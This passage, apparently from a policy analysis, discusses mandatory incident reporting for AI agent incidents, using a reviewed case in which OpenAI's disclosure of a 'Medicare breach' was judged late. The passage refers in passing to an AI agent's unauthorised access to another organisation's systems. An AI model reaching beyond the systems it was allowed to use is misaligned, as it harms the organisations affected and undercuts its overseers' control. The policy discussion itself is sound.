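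Incident reporting depends even less on the disputed assumptions, because it concerns events that have already happened. The review found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. Such a rule may swamp the authorities with reports. If one agent run in a million triggered a report, a billion runs would produce 1,000. A threshold based on unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would exclude most cases of harmless but unusual behaviour, while still covering the Medicare breach, even though no patient's data leaked.

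A reporting duty also needs someone ready to act on the reports. The review found that the government's incident procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for novel incidents like this one. Under a strict deadline, OpenAI would have sent its warning weeks earlier, but an email to the same public inbox could still have gone unread for a day and a half.
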